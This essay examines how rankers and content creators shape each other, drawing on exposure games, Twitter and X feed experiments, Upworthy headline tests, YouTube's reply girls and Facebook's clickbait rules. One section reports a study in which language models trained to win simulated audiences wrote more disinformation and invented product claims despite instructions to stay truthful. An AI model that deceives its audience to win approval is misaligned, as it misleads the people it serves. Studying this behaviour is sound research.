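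Creators can respond to a ranker without using any tricks. In the exposure games of Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, creators choose only what kind of content to make, and each wants as many views as possible. The ranker represents users and items as vectors, or lists of numbers, and gives an item a higher score for a user if their vectors point in similar directions. The probability that the user sees item i is

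exp(score of i / τ) / [sum of exp(score of j / τ) over all items j]

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Suppose the only two items are the knife lesson, which scores 0.9 for a keen cook, and a general household video, which scores 0.7. At a temperature of 0.1, the cook sees the knife lesson 88% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the cook sees it only 55% of the time, so a creator gains little by catering to cooks and might do better with something that mildly appeals to everyone.

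Hron and colleagues prove that at a high enough temperature, a creator has almost nothing to gain by departing from the average user's taste when the other creators follow it. At low temperatures, creators tend to spread out and defend niches. There may be no stable outcome in which each creator sticks to a single item, and creators could then keep changing their content indefinitely. Hron and colleagues also ran simulations with rankers trained on data from 943 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, and 13,698 users of the music site LastFM. At a temperature of 1, the simulated creators crowded together with both datasets.

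Raising the temperature helps the ranker learn about choices it is less certain of by showing them more often. If the pool of content is fixed, it also gives unusual content more views. But once creators respond to the ranking, a higher temperature can make content more uniform, even though nobody has deceived a viewer or exploited a flaw in the metric.

An ordinary A/B test, which compares two versions of a ranker on randomly chosen groups of users, would probably miss this. Hron and colleagues point out that creators take time to adapt and are hard to divide into such groups without limiting each creator to part of the audience. They propose auditing a new ranker before launch by computing the likely equilibrium. The accuracy of this audit depends on how realistic its model of creators is. They assume that creators are fully informed, rational and able to place an item anywhere in the ranker's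 vector space, and consider the last assumption perhaps the least realistic.

Exposure games don't measure user welfare, so they can't establish whether users lose. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula for who sees what, but rewards creators for engagement and assumes that a user's engagement equals the user's utility. In its simulations, lower temperatures, which make the ranking stricter, were better for both users and creators. Creators also compete for engagement in the clickbait game, so the harm there depends on a gap between engagement and utility that creators can exploit.

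A strict ranking may still have a drawback that Acharya and colleagues don't model, because it could lead creators to publish less. In *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) study how much creators publish when they stick to their own subjects. They find that more precise matching satisfies users better in the short run but reduces total output, because creators gain fewer views by publishing more. A creator who shares an audience equally with one rival can raise their share from 50% to 67% by doubling their output. If precise matching already gives the creator 99% of that audience, doubling output adds only half a percentage point, and the rival with 1% gains only about one point by doing the same.

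Yao and colleagues (some of whom worked at Meta, which owns Instagram) report that Instagram creators produce more when they get more views. The details are under a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can't check how strong the relation is or what causes it.

### Bad recommendations that nobody gamed

A pool can also deteriorate because it contains too much to test. Zou and Xu (2026), in *After One-Click Video*, describe platforms that show a new video to perhaps 100 people, then to 500 if it does well, and then to 2,500. In their simulation, 5% of new videos are good and total trial viewing is fixed. When the supply of mediocre videos grows, each video gets fewer trial viewers, and luck has more influence on which ones advance. This is regressional Goodhart with noise that increases as the pool grows.

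They ran their simulation with and without gaming, so its effect can be separated from the ranker's own errors. If the number of new videos triples and the additional ones are mediocre, almost everything that reaches the top level is still good. If their makers have tuned them to do well in the trials, only about 7% of the top level is good. At this volume, gaming accounts for practically all the damage. But with ten times as many videos as at the start, only about 12% of the top level is good even without gaming, and with a hundred times as many, about 0.1% is.

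The numbers are illustrative. Zou, whose team makes short videos professionally, based the assumed hundredfold increase on his experience of how many one person can make in a day if nobody checks their quality. When Zou and Xu halved or doubled one parameter at a time, good videos became a minority at anywhere from roughly three to forty times the original supply. Where a real platform would fall in that range is unknown.

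Cheap production can also distort the mix of content on a platform. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) considers creators who can either make something in their own field at a cost or have a generative AI model produce something for free. The AI output is drawn at random from a distribution that differs from what viewers want overall. Unless the platform intervenes, most creators choose the free option, so some subjects are oversupplied, others are undersupplied, and engagement falls. These creators respond to the money they expect to earn, but they don't make their items look better to the ranker than they are.

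In other cases the platform may recommend a poor match on purpose. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that earns its money from advertising and has to motivate creators with views. A larger audience makes a creator work harder, which improves the content for everyone who already watches it. The platform may therefore show an exceptional cookery channel to people who have no interest in cooking. Those people lose by watching, but the cookery fans gain, and the platform can earn more from advertising to the fans.

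Chen and colleagues find that showing videos to uninterested viewers can be optimal for the platform even when it knows everyone's tastes and abilities. The platform trades those viewers' satisfaction for something else, so the irrelevant recommendation comes from neither measurement error nor gaming. An analyst would therefore have to know what the platform was trying to achieve before attributing a bad recommendation to the ranker's errors or to gaming. When advertising becomes more profitable, the platform in this model relies more on paying creators and less on showing their work to uninterested viewers.

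### How much of the loss comes from creators

The clickbait game is simple enough to compute the fixed-pool and fixed-ranker comparisons exactly. In the example with γ = 0.1, creators put neither quality nor tricks into their items when recommendations are random, and the user's utility is 1. If the platform switches to engagement ranking, utility stays at 1 as long as the pool is unchanged, but falls to 0.01 once creators respond.

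Suppose the platform then tries to repair the damage by ranking on quality. With the existing pool, the user's utility rises only from 0.013 to 0.02, because most of the items are worth nothing to the user. After creators adapt to the new ranking, it reaches 1.67. A test on the existing pool would have shown little benefit from changing the ranker. Simulations can make the same kind of comparison in games that are too complicated to solve by hand. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) compares simulated creators who act strategically with a baseline in which they don't.

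Nearly the whole loss in the clickbait game therefore comes from the creators' response. The ranker makes no errors about the metric, because it has exact information on how engaging each item is and which items each user will accept. If no items used tricks, engagement would equal quality and the ranker would order the items perfectly. Creators' behaviour can thus make a ranking fail even when the ranker makes no such errors, but only because the platform chose a metric that rewards tricks. A platform that could observe quality directly could remove that incentive.

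The resulting pool would look like a case of extremal Goodhart. As engagement rises from 0 to 2, the user's utility falls from 1 to 0, and it stays at 0 up to the maximum engagement of 4. A plot of quality instead of utility would rise towards the top of the engagement range, making the ranking look healthy.

These results don't show how much of a failure on an actual platform is due to creators. The loss depends on t, α and γ, which Immorlica and colleagues don't estimate from data. With α = 0, for instance, engagement ranking would do no worse than random recommendations. Immorlica and colleagues also assume that the ranker has perfect information, so none of the loss comes from its own errors. Related models often make similar simplifications. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025), for example, assumes that the platform can observe quality directly and that creators have perfect information,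 and acknowledges that neither is true in practice.

Relaxing these assumptions makes it harder to separate the ranker's own errors from gaming. In *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (2023), creators choose how clickable their items are, while the value that users get after clicking is fixed. The platform has to learn both from experience. Part of the loss then occurs only because the ranker is uncertain and creators exploit that uncertainty, much like the 1.7 points in the earlier example that neither change caused by itself.

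*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) separates three properties of a signal such as a click or a favourite: how faithfully it reflects what users value, how noisy it is, and how well it withstands manipulation by producers. An analyst can study the first two on existing content by comparing the signal with what users say they value. Studying the third also requires knowing how producers change their behaviour once the platform starts to reward the signal.

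## Experiments that hold the ranker or the supplier fixed

In a game-theoretic model, the analyst can compute what creators would make under any ranking. On a real platform, someone has to change the ranking or the creators' rewards and observe the effect, and outside researchers can rarely change both. Some reorder existing posts, while others leave the ranking alone and study which posts earn a reward or what authors do after receiving one.

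### Twitter's engagement ranking against a chronological feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two ways of filling the same person's Twitter feed. In February 2023, 806 users in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They could take part once in each of four waves, which probably explains why Immorlica and colleagues counted 1,730 participants when they reused the data to test their clickbait game.

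Participants rated authors' anger 0.47 standard deviations higher in the tweets that the engagement ranking picked than in the chronological feed. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The engagement ranking's tweets also expressed more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations), and readers felt worse about their own opponents after reading them (by 0.17). The results were similar when Milli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets' text instead.

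Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like these. They slightly preferred tweets from the engagement ranking overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. So the ranking that raised engagement showed people political tweets they said they wanted less than those in the chronological feed.

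Regressional Goodhart would not normally produce this result, because high-scoring items are still better on average than randomly chosen ones. But the chronological feed contains only accounts the user chose to follow, so it is not a random sample. The engagement ranking can also bring in strangers, and users may prefer the accounts they chose.

Another comparison in the same study holds the pool of tweets fixed more strictly. Each participant had rated about twenty tweets, and Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten that the participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less hostile than the engagement feed, even though its tweets were not chosen for their tone. Both feeds came from the same twenty or so tweets, so the ranker's choice accounts for the difference.

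The third feed's drawback was that it was less hostile mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents, including their attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Many tweets had tied ratings, and when the researchers broke the ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they got a much less hostile feed that didn't show readers more of their own side. A platform couldn't build either feed directly, because users rarely say what they want to see.

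### Moving hostile posts up and down

Milli and colleagues recorded reactions to individual tweets, whereas Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed what people saw for a week. In the summer before the 2024 presidential election, they recruited 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) who identified as Democrats or Republicans. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

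After three days without any change, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one randomly chosen group. This cut their exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts to the feed and raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than the controls, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder.

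Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in partisan hostility in the United States. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees. The study was published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, and Northeastern Global News gives the published effect as about two points in each direction.

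The pool of posts stayed the same during the experiment, because no author on X would notice a change in 1,256 feeds. But Piccardi and colleagues ranked posts by their content and did not alter X's metric, so their results are evidence of how hostile posts affect readers but don't explain why X has so many of them. X's ranker had also already selected every post in the experiment, including the added ones, which came from other participants' feeds.

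An engagement ranker would favour hostile posts, and authors would have a reason to write them, only if those posts earned engagement. The evidence that they do is mixed. Participants who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, against 0.52% in their control group, and those who saw fewer reshared 0.46%, against 0.74% in theirs. None of the differences in engagement was statistically significant, but the measure is noisy, since even a doubling of the reshare rate did not reach significance.

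Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, while hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This doesn't rule out that hostility raises engagement, because all of these posts had already passed X's ranker. If the ranker lets through only posts with high predicted engagement, the hostile and moderate posts that pass can look equally engaging even if hostile posts get more engagement among all the posts people write.

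### Feeds that keep the mark of an earlier ranker

A field experiment on X shows that the chronological feed isn't a baseline independent of the ranker, even though no engagement metric determines its order. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users (4,965, according to Nature Asia) to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023.

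Gauthier and colleagues report that moving users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Users who moved were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party identification and feelings towards the other party did not change detectably. These findings are compatible with Piccardi and colleagues' result, since switching the whole feed is a different treatment from removing nearly all hostile posts.

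Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from these accounts remained prominent after it was off. This could help explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes.

The baseline in the Twitter audit therefore already contained some of the ranker's influence. The engagement ranking may have changed which accounts users followed, and the chronological feed would then have reproduced that part of its effect. Milli and colleagues mention this possibility among the limits of their study.

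### The already adapted pool

The people writing tweets may also have changed, since by 2023 they had been writing for ranked feeds for years. If they had learned that angry tweets rank higher, their tweets would be angrier in any feed, including a chronological one. Comparing two feeds at one moment cannot detect an increase in anger that both share.

The invented numbers below give the share of angry tweets that readers see under each ranking.

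| Who wrote the tweets | Chronological feed | Engagement feed |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who have never written for an engagement ranking | 10% | 18% |
| Authors used to an engagement ranking | 20% | 35% |

An audit today can measure only the bottom row, where the engagement ranking adds 15 percentage points. This is less than the 25-point full effect of introducing the ranking, because it excludes the effect of what authors learned. It is more than the 8 points that the ranking would have added to the tweets of authors who had never adapted, because a ranker that favours anger promotes more of it when authors supply more. The 15 points correctly measure only what the ranker adds, given the tweets that people now write.

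If authors had adapted much further, an audit could instead find almost no effect, just as the strict and mild rankers did equally badly in the earlier example once there were enough odd videos. Milli and colleagues consider a less extreme case, in which authors have learned to produce what the ranking rewards, and note that the ranking's long-term effects may then be larger than those they measured.

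Even a long experiment can show how authors respond to a new ranking only if it changes the feeds of a large part of their audience. Seven weeks were enough for Gauthier and colleagues' participants to follow new accounts, but authors on X write for an audience of millions, and a few thousand readers with a different feed barely affect the number of likes a post gets.

### Which headlines earned clicks

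Evidence on suppliers must start with what they are rewarded for. The website Upworthy, known for clickbait, left an unusually good record of this because it tested headlines on its own visitors. Each test showed different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) started with 22,743 tests run between January 2013 and April 2015. They kept the 12,448 that compared at least two different headlines, which covered 53,699 headlines and about 205 million views.

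In relative terms, each additional negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every ten thousand views. That gain is tiny for a single story, but a ranker that sorts by predicted clicks, or an editor who always publishes the winning headline, can act on differences that small.

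Robertson and colleagues also found that words associated with sadness increased clicks, words associated with fear reduced them, and words associated with anger had no significant effect. The result for anger seems at odds with the angry tweets in the Twitter audit. The contrast suggests that people may choose what to read privately and what to share publicly for different reasons. A metric based on clicks could then reward different content from one that also counts reposts and replies.

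The tests randomised whole headlines, not individual words. In one test, 0.92% of viewers clicked a headline about a woman raped at work, while 0.21% clicked another headline for the same story, which asked readers to give twelve minutes in support of the troops. The two headlines differ in much more than their number of negative words. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity and tried several dictionaries of emotional words, but negative headlines may also be more specific or more surprising, and the estimate could partly reflect those differences.

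According to *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive*, the site also probably failed to randomise headlines properly between June 2013 and January 2014. This technical fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. The Upworthy Research Archive (2024) alerted seven research teams, who repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests and found no material changes in their results.

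The tests show that a supplier who wants clicks has an incentive to describe the same story in more negative words, but they don't show that suppliers acted on it. Upworthy's editors, who commonly wrote 25 headlines for a story before choosing which to test, used slightly more positive words than negative ones, possibly because the site presented itself as a source of positive news. The tests also didn't measure whether readers were glad they had clicked, so a negative word could have been a lure or a fair description of a grim story.

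Clicks also fell over the life of the site. Stories published one standard deviation later had about 27% lower odds of being clicked, an effect some twenty times as large as that of a comparable change in negative words. Robertson and colleagues suggest that readers got used to the style, though changes in who visited the site could also have contributed. If readers did get used to it, what earns clicks at one time is a poor guide to what will earn them once many suppliers have adopted the same style.

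### Feedback and later outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users over time, collecting 12.7 million of their tweets. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court and half about an airline passenger whom staff had dragged off a plane. A classifier trained on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets identified expressions of moral outrage. The researchers then tested whether users expressed more outrage on days after their outraged tweets had received more likes and shares.

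Likes and shares did increase later outrage, but only slightly. If a user who usually got five likes and shares per tweet got ten for an outraged one, the model predicts 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. For somebody who posts ten outraged tweets a day, that is about a quarter of a tweet more. Brady and colleagues argue that small effects can add up over time and across a network, and that the effect may once have been larger, because it was weaker in users who had been tweeting for longer. If most adaptation happened before the data begin, a study of experienced authors underestimates how much the rewards shaped them, for the same reason that an audit of today's feeds does.

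The statistical model adjusts for how often people tweet, how many followers they have, how much outrage they expressed over the previous week, and how much feedback that outrage got. It can't rule out every other explanation, such as a two-day scandal that brings both more likes on the first day and more outrage on the second, although the results held up when the researchers allowed for events specific to each day. Two experiments with 240 participants in a simulated Twitter environment also support a causal effect of feedback.

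Users in this study needn't have known anything about Twitter's metric or received any money, so their behaviour comes closer to blind copying than to a cobra effect. Some of the adjustment did not require feedback on their own posts. In politically extreme networks, where outrage is common, users relied less on likes and shares when deciding whether to express it, since they could see what others were posting and follow the local norm.

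It is unclear how much of this is due to the ranker. Other users, who gave the likes, might have rewarded outrage in a chronological feed too. But the ranker influenced how many people saw each tweet and therefore how many could like it. Adjusting for follower count doesn't account for this, since the same author's tweets can reach many readers one day and few the next. To isolate the ranker's contribution, a researcher would have to change how widely outraged tweets circulate and then observe their authors.

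### Language models trained to win an audience

A software supplier can start with no experience of a particular audience and learn under controlled conditions. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used two small open language models, Qwen and Llama, in three competitive tasks: selling products, winning votes and promoting news on social media. In the social media task, the model wrote two posts about a news article. Twenty simulated readers, each a persona played by GPT-4o-mini, then said which post they preferred.

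El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In the simpler one, they trained the model only on the post that most readers preferred. In the other, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments on both posts. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new articles, and GPT-4o checked the posts for disinformation. The models had been instructed to stay truthful.

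| Model | Trained on | Gain in win rate (points above 50%) | Disinformation before training | Disinformation after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Winning posts | 5.4 | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen | Winning posts and comments | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama | Winning posts | 2.8 | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama | Winning posts and comments | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The second row is the 188.6% rise in disinformation reported in the abstract. The two Llama rows received less attention but matter just as much here, because Llama became more popular with the audience while writing less disinformation. In the other tasks, misconduct rates rose for both models. Claims in sales pitches that contradicted or went beyond the product description rose from 2.3% to 2.6% for Llama, and in one example a trained model invented a silicone material for a watch case. For Qwen, disinformation in election messages rose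 from 5.7% to 7.2% after training with comments.

Platform data rarely allow a fixed-ranker comparison like this one. The audience stays the same, and the researchers have the supplier's work from before and after it learned what that audience likes. No one told the models to deceive. The simpler training method only trains them to repeat what won, much as careless research methods spread in Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories. The earlier work isn't entirely free of adaptation to ranking, since the models presumably learned to write partly from posts that people had composed for ranked feeds.

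Qwen's false or unsupported claims rose from 9 to 14 per thousand after it was trained on winning sales pitches, but its win rate improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the claims did so little to win over buyers, the training itself may have made the model less careful, whatever the audience preferred. Comparing the trained model with an untrained one can't separate this effect from that of the audience's preferences. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the increase comes from the training itself.

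The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the personas' life stories with demographic profiles, the models again won more often, but the increases in disinformation and encouragement of harmful behaviour mostly shrank, disappeared or reversed. Populist language in election messages still rose for both models, and so did misrepresentation in sales.

El and Zou acknowledge that real readers, unlike both simulated audiences, can check claims elsewhere and punish fabrication. They also tested one trained model on people. In 520 of 925 comparisons, participants found the trained Llama's product description more likely to make them buy than the untrained one's. So the persuasive skill carried over from simulated readers to real ones, but this test didn't measure whether the false claims persuaded them.

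### Varying the ranker and the suppliers together

To fill all four cells of the table of angry tweets with real data, a researcher would need authors with different histories. The researcher could set up several dozen separate online communities and randomly give half of them a chronological feed and the other half an engagement ranking. After some months, when authors have had time to adapt, new readers would see posts from both kinds of community under both kinds of ranking. This would allow fixed-pool and fixed-ranker comparisons.

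Each author's audience would have to lie within a single community, to avoid the difficulty that Hron and colleagues see in ordinary A/B tests. The researcher would also need many communities, because authors influence each other, so a thousand people in one community provide much less evidence than a thousand separate cases. Ideally, the participants would have little experience of ranked platforms, though such people would be hard to find in 2026.

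The readers in the final stage should start without following any accounts, because the algorithm's influence persisted for so long in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. They should also rate the posts by some standard other than engagement, because if clicks were the only outcome measured, a trick that attracted clicks would count as an improvement.

A browser extension can't vary both the ranking and the authors' rewards, because it changes only what its users see. A platform could vary both, and so could researchers who build a small social network, though the rewards on their network would be less realistic. None of the studies discussed here varied both, although Milli and colleagues call for experiments on how such effects develop through feedback over time.

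This would be easiest to test in El and Zou's simulation. They checked posts from the untrained and trained models without first picking the audience's favourites, so their figures describe what suppliers produce before ranking. For Qwen with comments, 1.7% of posts contained disinformation before training and 4.8% after. The remaining step would be to check only the posts that the audience prefers from each model. If the untrained model's favourites already contained 4.8% disinformation, selection alone would increase disinformation as much as training does. If they contained 1.7%, the audience would not be favouring disinformation in the original pool, and the increase would have to come from how the model changed.

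Whenever platforms have changed a metric for everyone at once, real creators have responded. But such a change leaves no creators under the old metric for comparison.

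## Clickbait before and after YouTube and Facebook changed their metrics

When a platform changes its metric for everyone, it leaves no comparison group, but timing can partly make up for this. A ranker can reorder existing content overnight, while creators need days or months to notice the change and make something new. A jump on the first day is therefore mostly the ranker's effect, and later changes may include the creators' response.

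It also matters whether a study counts posts or views. The number and type of posts reflect creators' decisions, but views and visits also depend on the ranker, so they can fall by half even if nobody changes a headline.

### The reply girls

YouTube once let users publish a video as a response to another, and the response could appear among the related videos beside the original. In July 2011, Alejandra Gaitan, a young woman in Montreal, started a channel called thereplygirl for such responses. Other women copied her, and YouTube users called them "reply girls". Fruzsina Eördögh covered them for the Daily Dot, an online newspaper.

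According to Eördögh's *YouTube or boob tube?* (2012), some YouTube uploaders copied all of a popular video's tags, the keywords attached to it, so that their own videos would appear next to it. They attracted clicks with thumbnails showing cleavage. Each of them uploaded 5 to 15 videos a day, and what they said in them often made little or no sense.

Many reply girls belonged to YouTube's partner programme and earned a share of the advertising revenue, so the programme rewarded them for gaming the ranking, a cobra effect. In *Confessions of a reply girl* (2012), Gaitan told Eördögh that she had made roughly $15,000 a month from at least five videos a day, or at most about $100 per video. Her figure is hard to check because YouTube did not allow partners to disclose their earnings. At the peak, about a dozen people and some automated accounts imitated her.

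The ranker's design made this easier because, according to Eördögh, YouTube counted dislikes and angry comments the same as any other response, so viewers who objected to a video helped to promote it. But nobody would have uploaded ten incoherent replies a day if the ranking hadn't rewarded them, so the videos themselves were the creators' response to the ranking.

### Whether YouTube changed its metric because of them

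YouTube had begun planning to replace clicks as its metric before the reply girls became a serious problem. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, its engineers had applied machine learning to recommendations and set the system to maximise clicks. Views surged, but the team noticed that users were hopping from one video to the next. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click a picture of a knockout and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. If the frustrated user then tried several more videos, the system counted each click as a success.

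In September 2011, Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director responsible for recommendations, emailed YouTube's leaders to propose watch time as the goal. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* quotes the email as it appears in a book by the investor John Doerr. Gaitan's channel was about two months old when Goodrow sent the email, and Eördögh dates the reply girls' dominance of related videos from November 2011 to February 2012.

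Complaints from other creators peaked in late February. On 1 March, a spokesman said that YouTube was treating the reply girls as spam, as Eördögh reported in *The end is nigh for YouTube's reply girls* (2012). Shortly afterwards, YouTube announced that from the following week its recommendations would give more weight to time watched. The announcement mentioned misleading thumbnails but not reply girls. The new ranking took effect on 14 or 15 March, depending on the account.

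Eördögh presented the change to watch time as YouTube's answer to the reply girls, but the quoted remarks from the spokesman are about spam and individual cases, not watch time. Goodrow told WNYC Studios that the change was "not just in reaction" to reply girls or other gaming of view counts, and that his team had been working on it since the previous year.

YouTube had reason to describe the change as a planned improvement rather than an emergency repair, so Goodrow's later statement is weak evidence by itself. His September email is stronger evidence because he wrote it before the complaints. The reply girls may still have affected the timing of the change. YouTube alluded to them that August, when it gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example of what its click-based ranking had rewarded.

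### One day, two weeks and seven weeks

When YouTube switched to watch time, its daily views fell by about 20% in a single day, according to Business Insider. Creators can't replace a site's content in a day, so practically all of this drop came from the ranker. The switch is therefore close to a fixed-pool comparison across a whole platform.

A person who watches one long video has less time to click on others, so views would have fallen somewhat even if every video had been good. The 20% drop in views therefore doesn't measure how many had been worthless. It also doesn't show that the ranker's own errors caused the problem, because creators had made some of the demoted videos for the old ranking. Goodrow remembered a call from a man who had quit his job to make what Goodrow considered misleading videos and could no longer pay his mortgage.

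Business Insider also cites a rise in average watch time from one minute to four. The figures compare May 2012 with the year before, so the rise includes the effects of the new ranking, any response by creators, and everything else that changed in that year.

Gaitan announced that she would keep making replies for two weeks to test the new ranking, which kept one creator's behavior roughly constant while the ranker changed. She gave her results to Eördögh for *YouTube's traffic still affected by the Reply Girls* (2012). Her replies had previously stayed among the related videos for one or two days, but now stayed for only one to five hours. She used to get hundreds of thousands of views and was now lucky to get 1,000.

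Gaitan also opened a second channel, which did equally badly, so a penalty on the first channel can't explain the drop. YouTube could still have taken separate measures against spam that affected both channels, and the figures are Gaitan's own. The new ranking affected creators who had nothing to do with replies, too. Kaleb Nation reported losing at least 15% of his traffic, while Joe Penna gained 15%.

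Most of the reply girls had stopped before the new ranking began. Eördögh reports in *YouTube seeks to shut down reply girls* (2012) that of the dozens active in February, only Gaitan was left on 14 March. By then viewers had flagged the women's videos, and some had sent death threats. Machinima, a company that managed YouTube channels, had cancelled its contract with Megan Lee Heart, the most popular of them. Anyone who compared February with late March would therefore credit the new metric with a decline that mostly preceded it. Some women may have left because they expected the change, but the harassment was also a sufficient reason to leave.

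Less than seven weeks later, Eördögh reported in *Reply girls return* (2012) that Heart and a newcomer were again appearing next to popular videos. Gaitan explained that they now repeated the popular video's title many times in their tags. *Why YouTube's reply girls are here to stay* (Eördögh, 2012) reports that Heart opened another channel, which had 55 videos and 160,000 views in its first five days, or about 2,900 views per video. On one day Heart uploaded 19 videos, all shorter than two minutes.

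Such short videos should do poorly in a ranking by watch time, but YouTube first selected related videos partly by their tags. Repeating tags worked on that earlier step, which the new metric hadn't fixed. The new metric may still have reduced the reward for each video. Heart's average was far below the hundreds of thousands of views that Gaitan remembered, although some of Heart's videos were only hours old and the two channels differed in other ways. A creator who can make a video in a few minutes can offset a lower reward by making more videos.

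Gaitan, by contrast, told Eördögh that she was making more personal and substantial replies, and that she avoided repeated tags because YouTube might close her account. So the same change led one creator to put more effort into her videos and another to look for a different weakness.

YouTube removed video responses in September 2013. It said that only 4 in every million users who saw one clicked on it, as Dunn reported in *YouTube puts an end to the 'reply girls' reign of spam* (2013). By then the spam had declined but not disappeared. Removing the feature also affected people who had used it honestly, such as a family that used responses to link the episodes of its web series.

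### Facebook's rules against clickbait

Facebook had a similar problem in its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that users see first. El-Arini and Tang (2014) explained in *News Feed FYI* that headlines withholding information get many clicks, so Facebook showed them to more people and placed them higher. In an initial survey, however, 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

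In 2014, Facebook added two signals to combat clickbait. One was how long people stayed away after clicking a link, since someone who returns at once probably didn't find what they wanted. The other was the ratio of clicks to likes and comments. Both signals let Facebook demote an existing article before its publisher changed anything.

The new metrics also created new errors. Digiday pointed out that a publisher who delivers the news efficiently might suffer, because readers finish a short report in seconds. The ranker could thus demote an honest news item along with clickbait, and the error would be entirely the ranker's.

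Upworthy is the usual example of the success of Facebook's reading-time rule. According to *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (2019), the site had over 80 million visitors a month less than two years after its founding in March 2012, but 20 million by November 2014. The paper attributes the drop to Facebook's use of reading time, which it dates to November 2013. Facebook announced the rule only in August 2014, so either it had used the signal before announcing it or part of the decline had another cause.

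A site's traffic from Facebook can be split into two factors:

visits = number of posts × average visits per post

Facebook can reduce the second factor overnight by moving the posts down. The publisher controls the first factor and influences the second by changing its headlines. Readers also matter. In Upworthy's own headline tests, later stories had lower odds of being clicked. A contributor to Entrepreneur wrote that Upworthy apologised for its clickbait and turned to original articles and video, which would be a real change in what it published. The drop in visitors doesn't measure that change, because the monthly totals combine all of these effects.

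Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, wrote that the 2014 update had helped but that Facebook Pages, the accounts of publishers and other organisations, still relied on clickbait. They didn't say how many did. Facebook had also made several other changes in the meantime, one of which, according to Fortune (2016), measured how long users spent with particular stories. This makes it harder to attribute any change in publishers' behaviour to the 2014 update.

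In 2016 Facebook switched from using readers' behaviour to using the wording of headlines to identify clickbait. Staff classified tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld necessary information or exaggerated the story. A program then identified phrases common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as a spam filter does. Facebook demoted links from Pages and websites that consistently used clickbait headlines, and promised to lift the penalty if they stopped.

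That promise gave publishers a reason to change, but they could also avoid the listed phrases and keep withholding information with different wording. To find out which they did, Facebook would have had to classify their later headlines by hand, without using the list, and its announcements don't report doing this.

In 2017, Facebook extended its clickbait system to individual posts (Babu, Liu and Zhang, *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*). The earlier rule looked for consistent offenders, so a Page that mixed occasional clickbait with ordinary headlines might have escaped it. Facebook also began to detect headlines that withhold information separately from those that exaggerate, using hundreds of thousands of classified headlines, and started tests in more languages.

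The 2019 paper on clickbait cites figures from BuzzSumo, a company that tracks how often people share articles. Before the 2017 change, the most successful headlines that withheld information got millions of Facebook shares. Afterwards, only two such posts got more than 200,000. Demotion alone could explain this fall, because even if publishers had kept writing the same headlines, fewer people would have seen and shared them.

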